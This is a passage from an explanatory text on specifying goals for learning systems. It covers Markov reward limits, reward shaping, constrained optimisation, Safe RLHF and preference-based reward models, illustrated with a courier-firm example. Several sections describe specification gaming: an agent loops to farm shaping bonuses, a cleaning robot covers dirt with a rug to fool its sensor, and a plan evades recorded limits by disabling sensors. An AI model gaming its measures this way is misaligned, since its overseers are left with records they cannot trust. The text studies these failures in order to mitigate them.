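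Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward is suitable in all of them.

Another of their examples, in which two policies differ only in a state the system never reaches, is less convincing as a limit on rewards. The courier firm might prefer a driver who would slow down in snow, even in a town where it never snows. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences because both policies produce the same histories.

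### Several measures, risk and unused options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, use a stricter test, in which the reward has to rank all policies in the right order. Making one given deterministic policy the best is easy, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that policy would take and 0 for any other. But a designer who could write down all those actions wouldn't need to search for a policy. Skalse and Abate also point out that in complex environments the search rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

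By this test, a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only if the combined goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the utilities of different people. Skalse and Abate's result means that a single Markov reward can't express the goal of making the lowest of several totals as high as possible, unless the same total is lowest under every policy. If the courier firm wants to improve deliveries in whichever of two districts has had fewer, the best next delivery depends on where the vans have already been, which a reward based only on their present location can't take into account. A single Markov reward also can't express the goal of maximising one total while keeping another within a limit, which may require choosing between policies at random.

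Skalse and Abate illustrate risk with a choice between a certain total reward of 5 and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble has the higher expected total, 5.5. A cautious designer might take the square root of each total before averaging, which gives 2.24 for the safe option and 1.66 for the gamble. Rewards for separate steps could have the same effect only if the same step were worth different amounts at different times, because an extra point raises the square root by 1 if the total so far is 0, but by only 0.05 if it is 100.

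Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order, one reward's totals must equal the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The ranking here includes sequences that can't happen in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that in some environments, such as a tree-shaped one where the system never returns to an earlier state, the totals can differ in other ways without changing the order, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail to use this.

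Some goals concern what a system could do, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is the instruction that a system should always be able to return to where it started. The courier firm might similarly want its electric vans always to have enough charge to return to the depot. With a fixed road map, the firm could list every combination of position and charge from which a van couldn't get back and attach a negative reward to each, but a bridge closure would make the list wrong.

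In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express any given modal task. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express the task in all environments, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. They think this rules out ordinary rewards for practical purposes, because reinforcement learning is meant for unfamiliar environments. Their objection is weaker when the designer has a reliable map of the environment. Even then, modal tasks can be useful, since a system that avoids risky states has some margin for error if its simulator made the world look safer than it is.

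### Strict priorities and incomparable goods

Strict priorities are often called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose the firm always prefers fewer braking events and compares minutes only to break a tie. It then ranks plan C first, then B, then A, and a weighted sum with w above 2.33 gives the same ranking.

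Suppose another plan takes 40 minutes and has one braking event in a thousand trips. Strict priority still puts C first, but the weighted sum does so only if w is above 10,000. If the event happens once in a million trips, w has to be above 10 million. The required weight keeps growing as the event gets rarer, so no finite weight matches strict priority for every possible plan.

This violates continuity. Suppose the best outcome is 40 minutes without an event, the middle one is 50 minutes without an event, and the worst is 40 minutes with an event. The firm prefers a certain 50 minutes to any gamble between the best and worst outcomes, however small the chance of the worst. It prefers the gamble only when that chance is zero, so no probability makes it indifferent.

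Some people treat certain rules as absolute. A firm that claims to do so may only mean that w is very large, since a truly absolute rule would have it accept an hour's delay to avoid a one in a billion chance of a hard stop. The mathematics can accommodate absolute rules. In 1953 Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and obtained utilities with several dimensions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for lexicographic goals in Markov decision processes. Abel and Ho, in their catalogue of ways to state a goal, mark lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov rewards but unsuited to dynamic programming. Skalse and Abate note that algorithms for learning with strict priorities exist.

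Several rewards also help with the vans. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it. The firm could keep separate totals for the red and blue vans, and accept only policies that earn something on both.

Other objections concern completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on whether some values, such as happiness and justice, are impossible to compare. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. If you found two jobs equally good, an extra £100 a year in one of them should make you prefer it. If it doesn't, you probably didn't find them equally good.

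A reward that includes both values always sets a rate of exchange between them. The firm may have no opinion about how many minutes a serious injury is worth, but the system will act on some answer. One defence of rewards is that the firm has to choose a plan anyway, and if it picks C over A, it is acting as though an event were worth at least 2 minutes. But a firm without a settled rate might choose differently next time, and then the reward would have no stable preference to represent. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that utility theory can do without completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan recommend being open to other ways of describing goals and knowing what a reward leaves out.

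### Adding to the state or changing the discount

A common reply to these examples is that the state left something out. If the afternoon state includes which van went out in the morning, a reward of 1 for using the other one is enough. The squared penalty that favoured plan B can also be added one event at a time if the state includes the number of braking events so far. The first event adds 0.2 minutes, the second 0.6, the third 1.0 and the fourth 1.4, for a total of 0.2 × 4² = 3.2 minutes.

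Adding information to the state makes the problem bigger. A counter from 0 to 10 multiplies the number of states by 11, and keeping the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for focusing on Markov rewards.

A larger state also doesn't help if the preferences violate one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe a system that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus 3 times its variance. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.75. Adding the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, so the score is 1.

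Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest letting the reward also depend on the first number. This makes it possible to reward the better policy, but the score also violates independence, so no reward reproduces all of its rankings. A guaranteed 2 scores higher than a guaranteed 0, but a coin toss between them scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower than a guaranteed 0.

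Another reply is to change the discount. Silviu Pitis argued in 2019 that a fixed discount factor γ can't represent every preference we might consider rational, and he let γ depend on the state and the action. This makes sense if steps differ in length. If the firm discounts by a factor of 0.999 per minute, it should discount an hour-long step by a factor of about 0.94. Varying the discount doesn't solve the problem of the vans, since no discount factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

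*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) uses Pitis's form of the Bellman equation but weakens the independence axiom. Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. Under the full axiom, a coin toss between two actions can't be better than both of them, so the bonus looks irrational. The paper applies independence only to randomness in the environment, and the bonus then follows from the axioms. So whether a behaviour counts as rational can depend on which kinds of randomness the axioms cover.

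Abel and Ho treat reward as notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function has meaning only through the preferences between policies that it represents. Two reward functions with different numbers can therefore mean the same thing. On this view, the impossibility results are limits of one notation. Wanting both vans to go out is not necessarily wrong, and a different notation may express it easily.

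### Harmless changes to a reward

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, because all the totals scale in proportion. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking. If a van gets −1 per minute, a 30-minute trip scores −30 and a 50-minute trip scores −50. After adding 2 to each minute's reward, the trips score 30 and 50, so the slower one ranks higher. Adding a constant is safe if all policies run for the same number of steps.

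Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) on bonuses for progress describe a row of four places with a goal after the last one. Each move between neighbouring places gives a reward of −1, and moving from the fourth place to the goal gives a reward of 100. Going straight from the first place to the goal therefore gives a total reward of 97.

Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move to the right between these places. Going straight to the goal now earns 106. Moving right earns 2 and moving back left loses 1, so a system that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip. If it does this for long enough, it can get more than 106 without ever reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist rode in circles because its reward had this defect. In a similar example from Brown University (2024), a robot footballer gets a bonus for reaching the ball, and the bonuses add up to more than the reward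 for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call the number that their safe method assigns to each state s its potential, Φ(s). The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1, the four places have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. A move to the right still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a move to the left now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore earns −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus. Every route from the first place to the goal earns exactly 9 more than it did without a bonus, so the ranking of routes stays the same.

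Without the γ in the formula, the system could gain reward by moving back and forth between states. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two states have potentials of 0 and 10. If the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving to the higher-potential state adds 10, and moving back one step later subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9. The round trip gains 1. If the bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), moving up adds only 0.9 × 10 = 9 and moving back still subtracts 9 after discounting, so the round trip gains nothing.

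The same cancellation happens along any path. The discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts from s₀. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time. She also has to penalise herself for getting slower, because otherwise her best plan is to slow down and improve over and over.

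A good potential estimates how much reward the system can still expect from each state. For a robot that crosses a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and whose moves go as intended 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They report that such potentials can reduce learning time substantially. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its first estimates of how good each action is. The bonuses improve the learner's starting point but don't change the goal or correct any mistake in it.

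Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that a bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments. The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that this result relies on assumptions about which states can follow which, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar one in 2022 under weaker assumptions. A bonus of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, if the vans could only drive towards the depot, a plain bonus for getting closer would give them no loop to exploit.

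## Constraints and penalties

The courier firm can set a limit on braking events instead of choosing a weight for them. If it allows at most 4 events a day and wants the quickest plan that complies, it rules out A and chooses B, at 44 minutes, over C, at 50. It would not choose B under the penalty formula, whatever the weight.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that people who train neural networks should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint rather than add it to the loss with a fixed weight. They do not object to penalties for preferences that people are willing to trade off.

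### When a weight can replace a limit

In some problems the two approaches give the same answer. Suppose the firm could choose any number of braking events e from 0 to 10, and deliveries took

50 − 4e + 0.2e² minutes

The two ends match plans C and A. The first event saves 3.8 minutes and the tenth saves only 0.2. With a limit of 4 events, the firm chooses e = 4, which takes 37.2 minutes. A penalty of 2.4 minutes per event gives the same choice, because at e = 4 the time falls at a rate of exactly 2.4 minutes per event. This penalty weight is called the Lagrange multiplier of the limit.

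Ramirez and colleagues prove that the right multiplier works this way for convex problems, which are roughly those where the graphs of the cost and the limited quantity never rise above a straight line between two of their points. The firm still has to find the multiplier, which would be 1.6 for a limit of 6 events, and it can only do so if it knows the curve.

### When no weight works

Ramirez and colleagues also give an example where every fixed weight fails. The task is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below ε. Since cos(x) falls as x rises, the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is π/6 for ε = 0.5.

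The penalty version minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x) for some fixed weight c.

| x | cos(x) | sin(x) | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 0.577 | Score at c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

If c is below 1, the lowest score is at π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit. If c is above 1, the lowest score is at 0, where sin(x) is 0. At c = 1, both points have the lowest score. The Lagrange multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577 here. Setting c to this value gives π/6 the highest score on the whole interval, but we wanted it to have the lowest.

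Plan B has the same problem, because it takes longer than the point with 4 events on the straight line between A and C. A designer can't easily check for this in advance because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, that requires knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, and finding the curve means solving the constrained problem.

### Seven training runs for one weight

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a small neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. They tried a very small and a very large penalty weight, then kept narrowing the range between them, with a full training run for each attempt.

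| Run | Weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They stopped at the seventh run because its result, 50.5%, was within one percentage point of the target, although still over the limit. Accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in every run, so a badly chosen weight wasted time here but did little harm to performance.

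A bad weight did more damage in their second experiment. A simple classifier had to give one of two equally common classes an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 fixed weights between 0 and 100, the one that came closest to 70% gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%, and did so for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works.

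Another argument for limits is that they make people more accountable. An auditor can check "at most 4 events", and anyone can see if the firm raises the limit to 6. Lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, even when lowering w from 2.5 to 1.5 changes the best plan from C to A and raises the number of events from 0 to 10. This is a good reason to publish a limit but a weaker reason to train with a constraint, because a regulator could set a limit of 4 and measure the result whether the firm used a constraint or a penalty.

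### A weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method starts from the formula

L = minutes + λ × (events − 4)

where λ is a weight that changes during the search. It works as follows.

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Choose the plan with the lowest L. (In a neural network, the procedure only takes a small step towards a lower L.)
3. Add η × (events − 4) to λ, where η is a step size. The weight rises if the plan breaks the limit and falls if the plan has room to spare.
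4. If λ is now negative, set it to 0. Go back to step 2.

With η = 0.15, the courier firm gets this sequence:

| Round | λ | Chosen plan | Events − 4 | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | A | 6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | A | 6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | C | −4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | C | −4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | A | 6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.4 | C | −4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 1.8 | A | 6 | 2.7 |

Rounds 4 to 8 then repeat forever. They use A twice and C three times, for an average of 4 events and 42 minutes. The procedure never chooses B, and if the firm stops it, the firm is left with either A or C.

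Ramirez and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the cosine example, where the basic method circled the answer or got stuck at one end. They fixed this by making the weight respond to the present violation as well as to the accumulated ones. This is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which replaces the straight-line charge for events with a curved one. For the courier firm, one version is to choose the plan with the lowest value of

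minutes + max(0, λ + 0.5 × (events − 4))² − λ²

and then to set λ to max(0, λ + 0.5 × (events − 4)). Starting from λ = 0, this picks A, then C, then B. Plan B has exactly 4 events, so λ stops changing and the procedure stays there.

### Objections to constraints

Ramirez and colleagues discuss several objections to their own position, including that a limit can draw too sharp a line. With a limit of 4 events, the firm would reject a plan with 5 events and 31 minutes in favour of B at 44 minutes, which makes little sense if the limit was a rough guess.

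Another objection is that constrained training is harder. The extra computing time was small in their tests, at 5.2% and 1.6%. But the procedure has to estimate violations from small batches of data, so the weight fluctuates and may oscillate or diverge. The remedies add settings that someone has to tune. Ramirez and colleagues reply that a fixed penalty has the same noise and only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight.

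A model can also meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model to plan routes for a car, with a target of 99% for each of three requirements. It missed all three targets on difficult test scenes, where it avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7% of cases, stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% and drove in the correct direction in 98.9%. On a second set of artificial scenes, the figures fell to 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%. It still did better than the models trained with fixed weights, with an overall score of 0.774 on the first set against their best of 0.623.

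### Limits on averages and on single days

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more costs and a limit for each. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost i, and bᵢ is its limit, the problem is to

maximise J(π), subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every i

The totals are often discounted, which weakens the limit on later events. At γ = 0.99, a braking event 100 steps from now counts as 0.37 of an event.

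The limit applies to an expected total, so the policy can exceed it on some days and stay under it on others. The best policy for the courier firm is to use A on 40% of days and C on 60%, which averages 4 events and 42 minutes. This is 2 minutes faster than B, but the days that use A have 10 events each. If the firm wants at most 4 events every day, the mixture is unacceptable and B is the best plan. An average limit makes sense for brake pad wear, which adds up over time. It makes less sense if one day with ten hard stops is much more dangerous than ten days with one. Most research concerns average limits, and *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) notes that researchers know much less about constraints that must hold at every step.

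The 40/60 mixture is also the only best policy under the average limit, and no ordinary reward can make it the only best one. A mixture's expected reward is a weighted average of the two plans' rewards, so it can't be higher than both. If the mixture is the best policy, A and C must be equally good. At w = 2, for example, A, C and every mixture of them score 50, including A every day, which breaks the limit. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that in rock, paper, scissors, no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play each with equal probability.

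It is therefore a mistake to put the right multipliers into a single reward and expect an ordinary learning algorithm to find the constrained answer. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls this the "scalarization fallacy". The mistake usually does little harm when the limit is extreme. For example, if the firm allows no events, the answer is C every day, and a large enough weight also gives that answer.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) points out that average limits also conflict with the independence axiom. The firm prefers C to A because A breaks the limit, but it would rather choose A on 40% of days and C on the rest than choose C every day.

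Under a constraint, the right amount of randomness in a policy can depend on where the system is likely to start. An ordinary Markov decision process has one policy that is best from every starting state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with a left and a right state. Going right from the left state earns a reward of 1 but uses up 1 unit of a safety margin, while each step in the right state adds 1 unit. The average margin must not be negative. If we count only the first step and the system starts in the left state with probability 2/3, it can go right from there with probability at most 1/2. If it starts there with probability 3/4, the limit is 1/3.

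### Limits on harmful answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of its answers. People want answers that are helpful and harmless, and the two can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall judgement.

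The original aim was to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. This was too difficult to enforce for all possible answers, so Dai and colleagues used an average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The limit applies to the average cost of the answers, and a larger d makes it stricter. The Lagrangian method then adjusted the weight on cost during training. An average can hide serious harm. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is within the limit.

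After three rounds of training a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of its answers that raters considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This wasn't all due to the limit, since each round also used new ratings, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence for the adjustable weight. The highest and lowest fixed weights gave better results on one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. GPT-4, another language model, judged this comparison.

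*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and extends the method to provide one that holds with high confidence. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give each training example its own limit and multiplier, because a model can do well on average and badly on rare or difficult prompts. Some limits may be impossible to meet, so the method can loosen a limit, with a penalty for doing so. In three tasks with small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. Girgis and colleagues use a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of cases that break the rule, so very safe answers can't make up for a very harmful one.

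*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) set limits of 10% on harmful answers and 10% on refusals of harmless requests for a small model that answers questions about images. A second model scored the answers during training. It ranked them fairly well but estimated the refusal rate poorly. On a set of labelled answers, its average refusal probability was 18%, when the true rate was 2%.

If a scorer's average is too high by b, a limit of ε on the score is a limit of ε − b on the true rate. Here that limit is 10% − 16% = −6%, which no model can meet. The weight against refusals kept rising although the model hardly ever refused a harmless request, and this made the limit on harm harder to meet. On new harmful prompts, 7.6% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% after standard training without limits. Han then corrected the scorer's averages using a few hundred labelled answers, and the figure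 fell to 4.8%. These figures are averages over three training runs, as scored by an AI judge. On a sample of 200 answers, the judge agreed closely with one human annotator but missed about a quarter of the answers the annotator considered harmful.

Han also tested whether a fixed weight could do as well as an adjustable one. With a different scorer, the adjustable weight rose to 2 and then fell to 1.42 by the end of training, and 7.6% of answers were harmful. Fixing the weight at 2 gave 8.1%, while fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as having no limit. So the final weight from a successful run can work poorly if it is fixed from the start.

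### A robot that covers dirt with a rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a simulated robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up a piece and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The score comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so both actions raise it. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

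Osei trained one agent on the sensor's score and another with a penalty of 2 for each piece of dirt it covered or was still carrying at the end.

| | Sensor only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered to the bin | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Pieces covered with a rug | 2 | 0 |

The sensor could not tell the two agents apart. The penalty targets exactly what the sensor misses, because in this environment

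gain in sensor score = pieces delivered + pieces covered + pieces still carried

If a designer stopped the agent from covering or carrying off more than K pieces, the number delivered would be at least the gain in sensor score minus K. Osei proved this but didn't test it. The paper calls the method constrained, but the agent had a fixed-weight penalty instead of a limit.

The penalty may not explain all of the improvement either. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents were trained and tested on one fixed layout. Osei says that the second agent no longer abandoned dirt, but the paper's accounts give it a cost of 1 and no covered pieces, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a piece. The grid starts with 20 clean cells, so the first agent's score of 23 means that three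 pieces had disappeared from the sensor's view, but the accounts list only two.

### Plan D passes every limit

Osei could write a penalty for both tricks because they were the only ones the environment allowed. The courier firm doesn't know about plan D. If drivers can turn off the sensors again, D meets a limit of 4 recorded events, or even 0, and is faster than every other plan. The Lagrangian method would choose it in the first round. Since the recorded events are within the limit, λ would stay at 0, and an auditor who compared the record with the limit would find nothing wrong.

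Under plan D the record is 14 events too low, so by Han's formula a limit of 4 recorded events allows 4 + 14 = 18 actual ones. The firm could try to correct the record as Han corrected the scorer. But with the drivers' present habits, the record is only 0.14 events too low on average. This correction would lower the limit on recorded events from 4 to 3.86, which D still meets.

Han found that the scorer's error in estimating harm also changed as the model learned, and so used labelled answers from throughout a training run. For the courier firm, this would mean sending someone out with the vans after the new pay scheme starts, when drivers have a reason to turn the sensors off.

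## Losses, and objectives learned from data

Limits and weights apply to quantities that the firm can measure. Other quantities, such as a forecast of how long a delivery will take, have to come from a trained model. The loss used in training determines what the model's numbers mean.

### The best forecast depends on the loss

Suppose three deliveries on the same route took 10, 12 and 50 minutes, and the firm wants a single forecast m. With squared loss, it minimises

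(10 − m)² + (12 − m)² + (50 − m)²

The slope of this sum is 2 × (3m − 72), which is zero at m = 24, the mean. With absolute loss, the firm minimises

|10 − m| + |12 − m| + |50 − m|

The best forecast is now 12, the median. Moving it a minute either way takes it further from two of the outcomes and closer to only one.

The firm might also think that a minute of unexpected lateness is three times as bad as a minute of unexpected earliness. In the last column of the table, each late minute counts three times.

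| Forecast | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Late minutes count three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,448 | 40 | 116 |
| 24 | 1,016 | 52 | 104 |
| 50 | 3,044 | 78 | 78 |

Each forecast suits a different purpose. The 24-minute forecast is right for planning drivers' hours, because three deliveries at 24 minutes add up to the true total of 72. The 12-minute forecast is better for telling a customer how long a delivery typically takes, and the 50-minute forecast is best for a promise if the firm must pay when it breaks it. If the firm trains its model with squared loss because that is the software's default, and then sends the forecasts to customers, it gives them the mean without having decided to.

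### When one mistake is worse than another

Suppose missing a disease costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If a patient has the disease with probability q, raising the alarm costs 1 − q on average and staying silent costs 10q. The alarm is cheaper when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the general rule as

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

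In a group of 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk, a threshold of 1/2 raises no alarms and misses 200 cases. If one missed case is as bad as ten false alarms, those misses are as bad as 2,000 false alarms. A threshold of 1/11 raises an alarm for every patient, which gives 800 false alarms and no missed cases.

This rule needs accurate probabilities. A loss is "strictly proper" if a model can minimise it only by reporting the true probability. Squared loss has this property when we code the outcomes as 0 and 1, because the mean outcome minimises it and equals the share of ones. Absolute loss lacks the property because the median outcome minimises it. If 20% of a group has the disease, the median is 0, so the best report for the whole group is 0, and no threshold can recover the 20%. The usual choice is log loss, which is −ln(p) if the patient has the disease and −ln(1 − p) if not, where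 p is the reported probability.

Another option is to include the costs in training by multiplying the loss on patients with the disease by 10. The best report is then 10q/(10q + 1 − q). This equals 1/2 when q is 1/11, so the ordinary threshold of 1/2 gives the right alarms. In theory, the two methods lead to the same decisions.

Gans argues that weighting the loss and changing the threshold give different results when something limits how much the model learns, such as a term in the loss that favours simpler models. Suppose an ordinary loss would teach a model to separate patients into two equal groups with risks of 2% and 14%. Raising the alarm only for the second group has an average cost per patient equal to that of 0.53 false alarms. If training with weights makes the model separate patients less well, so that the groups' risks are 7% and 9%, both risks are below the alarm threshold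 of 1/11. The best decision is then never to raise the alarm, which has an average cost of 0.8, and changing the threshold can't recover the lost information.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training with a proper loss and applying the costs afterwards is at least as good for every decision as including the costs in training. But the conditions depend on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. Weights of 1 and 0.1 satisfy the condition on the loss, while weights of 10 and 1 don't. The larger weights make errors on the data matter more relative to the simplicity term, which can make the model learn more. Costs also change, which is a simpler reason to keep them out of training. If the hospital later decides that a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it can move the threshold to 1/21 without retraining.

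People must also act on the probabilities, which they don't always do well. Gans cites a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists knew that an AI system's probabilities were well calibrated (about 20% of the cases it rated at 20% had the disease). Many still overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. Building the costs into training can help by simplifying the output, but so can a screen that applies the threshold and displays a recommendation.

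### Surrogate losses

When all mistakes are equally bad, the number of mistakes is the obvious loss, but it is hard to train on. Training usually changes a model in small steps, in whatever direction lowers the loss, and a small step usually doesn't alter any of the model's answers. The number of mistakes then stays the same, so it doesn't indicate which direction would lower the loss.

Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, which does change gradually. Let the right answer y be 1 or −1, and let the sign of the score f(x) be the model's answer. The margin y × f(x) is positive when the answer is right. Two common surrogates are

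hinge loss = max(0, 1 − margin)

logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

Both fall as a wrong score gets closer to being right.

Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe worked out in 2006 when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises mistakes. They call a surrogate "classification-calibrated" if the score with the lowest expected loss always has the sign of the more probable answer. A convex surrogate is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined downward slope at a margin of zero, as the hinge and logistic losses do. They also prove limits on how many extra mistakes a model can make when its average loss is above the minimum. If its average hinge loss is within 0.03 of the lowest possible, its error rate is within 3 percentage points of the lowest possible.

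"Lowest possible" here means the lowest that any function could achieve, but a real model can represent only some functions. Suppose a model's score is w × x, where x is a measurement and training can change only w. The right answer is 1 for all eleven training examples, ten with x = 1 and one with x = −100. At w = 0.01, the model gets the first ten right and has a total hinge loss of 11.9. The lowest total is 10.1, at w = −0.01, where the model gets only the example with x = −100 right. Minimising the hinge loss in this model therefore leads to ten mistakes instead of one, even though the loss is calibrated.

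### Rewards fitted to people's comparisons

The firm eventually finds out how long a delivery took. Nothing comparable happens for the quality of a chatbot's answer, so developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict the choices. The standard formula comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

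If people prefer A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the matching gap r(A) − r(B) is ln 3, or about 1.1. The loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. For this pair, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.56 at a gap of 1.1 and 0.80 at a gap of 3. Training therefore penalises a reward model for making the gap too large as well as for favouring the wrong answer.

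The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a single value on a scale that all the judges share. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1. It can't represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

The formula also treats disagreement among judges as uncertainty. The gap is 1.1 whether every judge picks A three times out of four, or three quarters of the judges always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the second case, a chatbot that always gives answer A gives a quarter of people the answer they always reject.

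A larger gap in reward doesn't mean the difference matters more. Suppose people prefer an answer without spelling mistakes 99% of the time, but prefer the right dose of a medicine to a slightly wrong one only 55% of the time, because most of them can't tell which dose is right. The gaps are 4.6 for spelling and 0.2 for the dose. A system trained on this reward gains about 23 times as much reward from correcting its spelling as from correcting the dose.

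### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour, instead of relying on what they say they prefer. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward leads to their actions. The simplest assumption is that people always act optimally. Another is Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the expected return if the person takes the action and then acts optimally, and β is how reliably they choose the better action.

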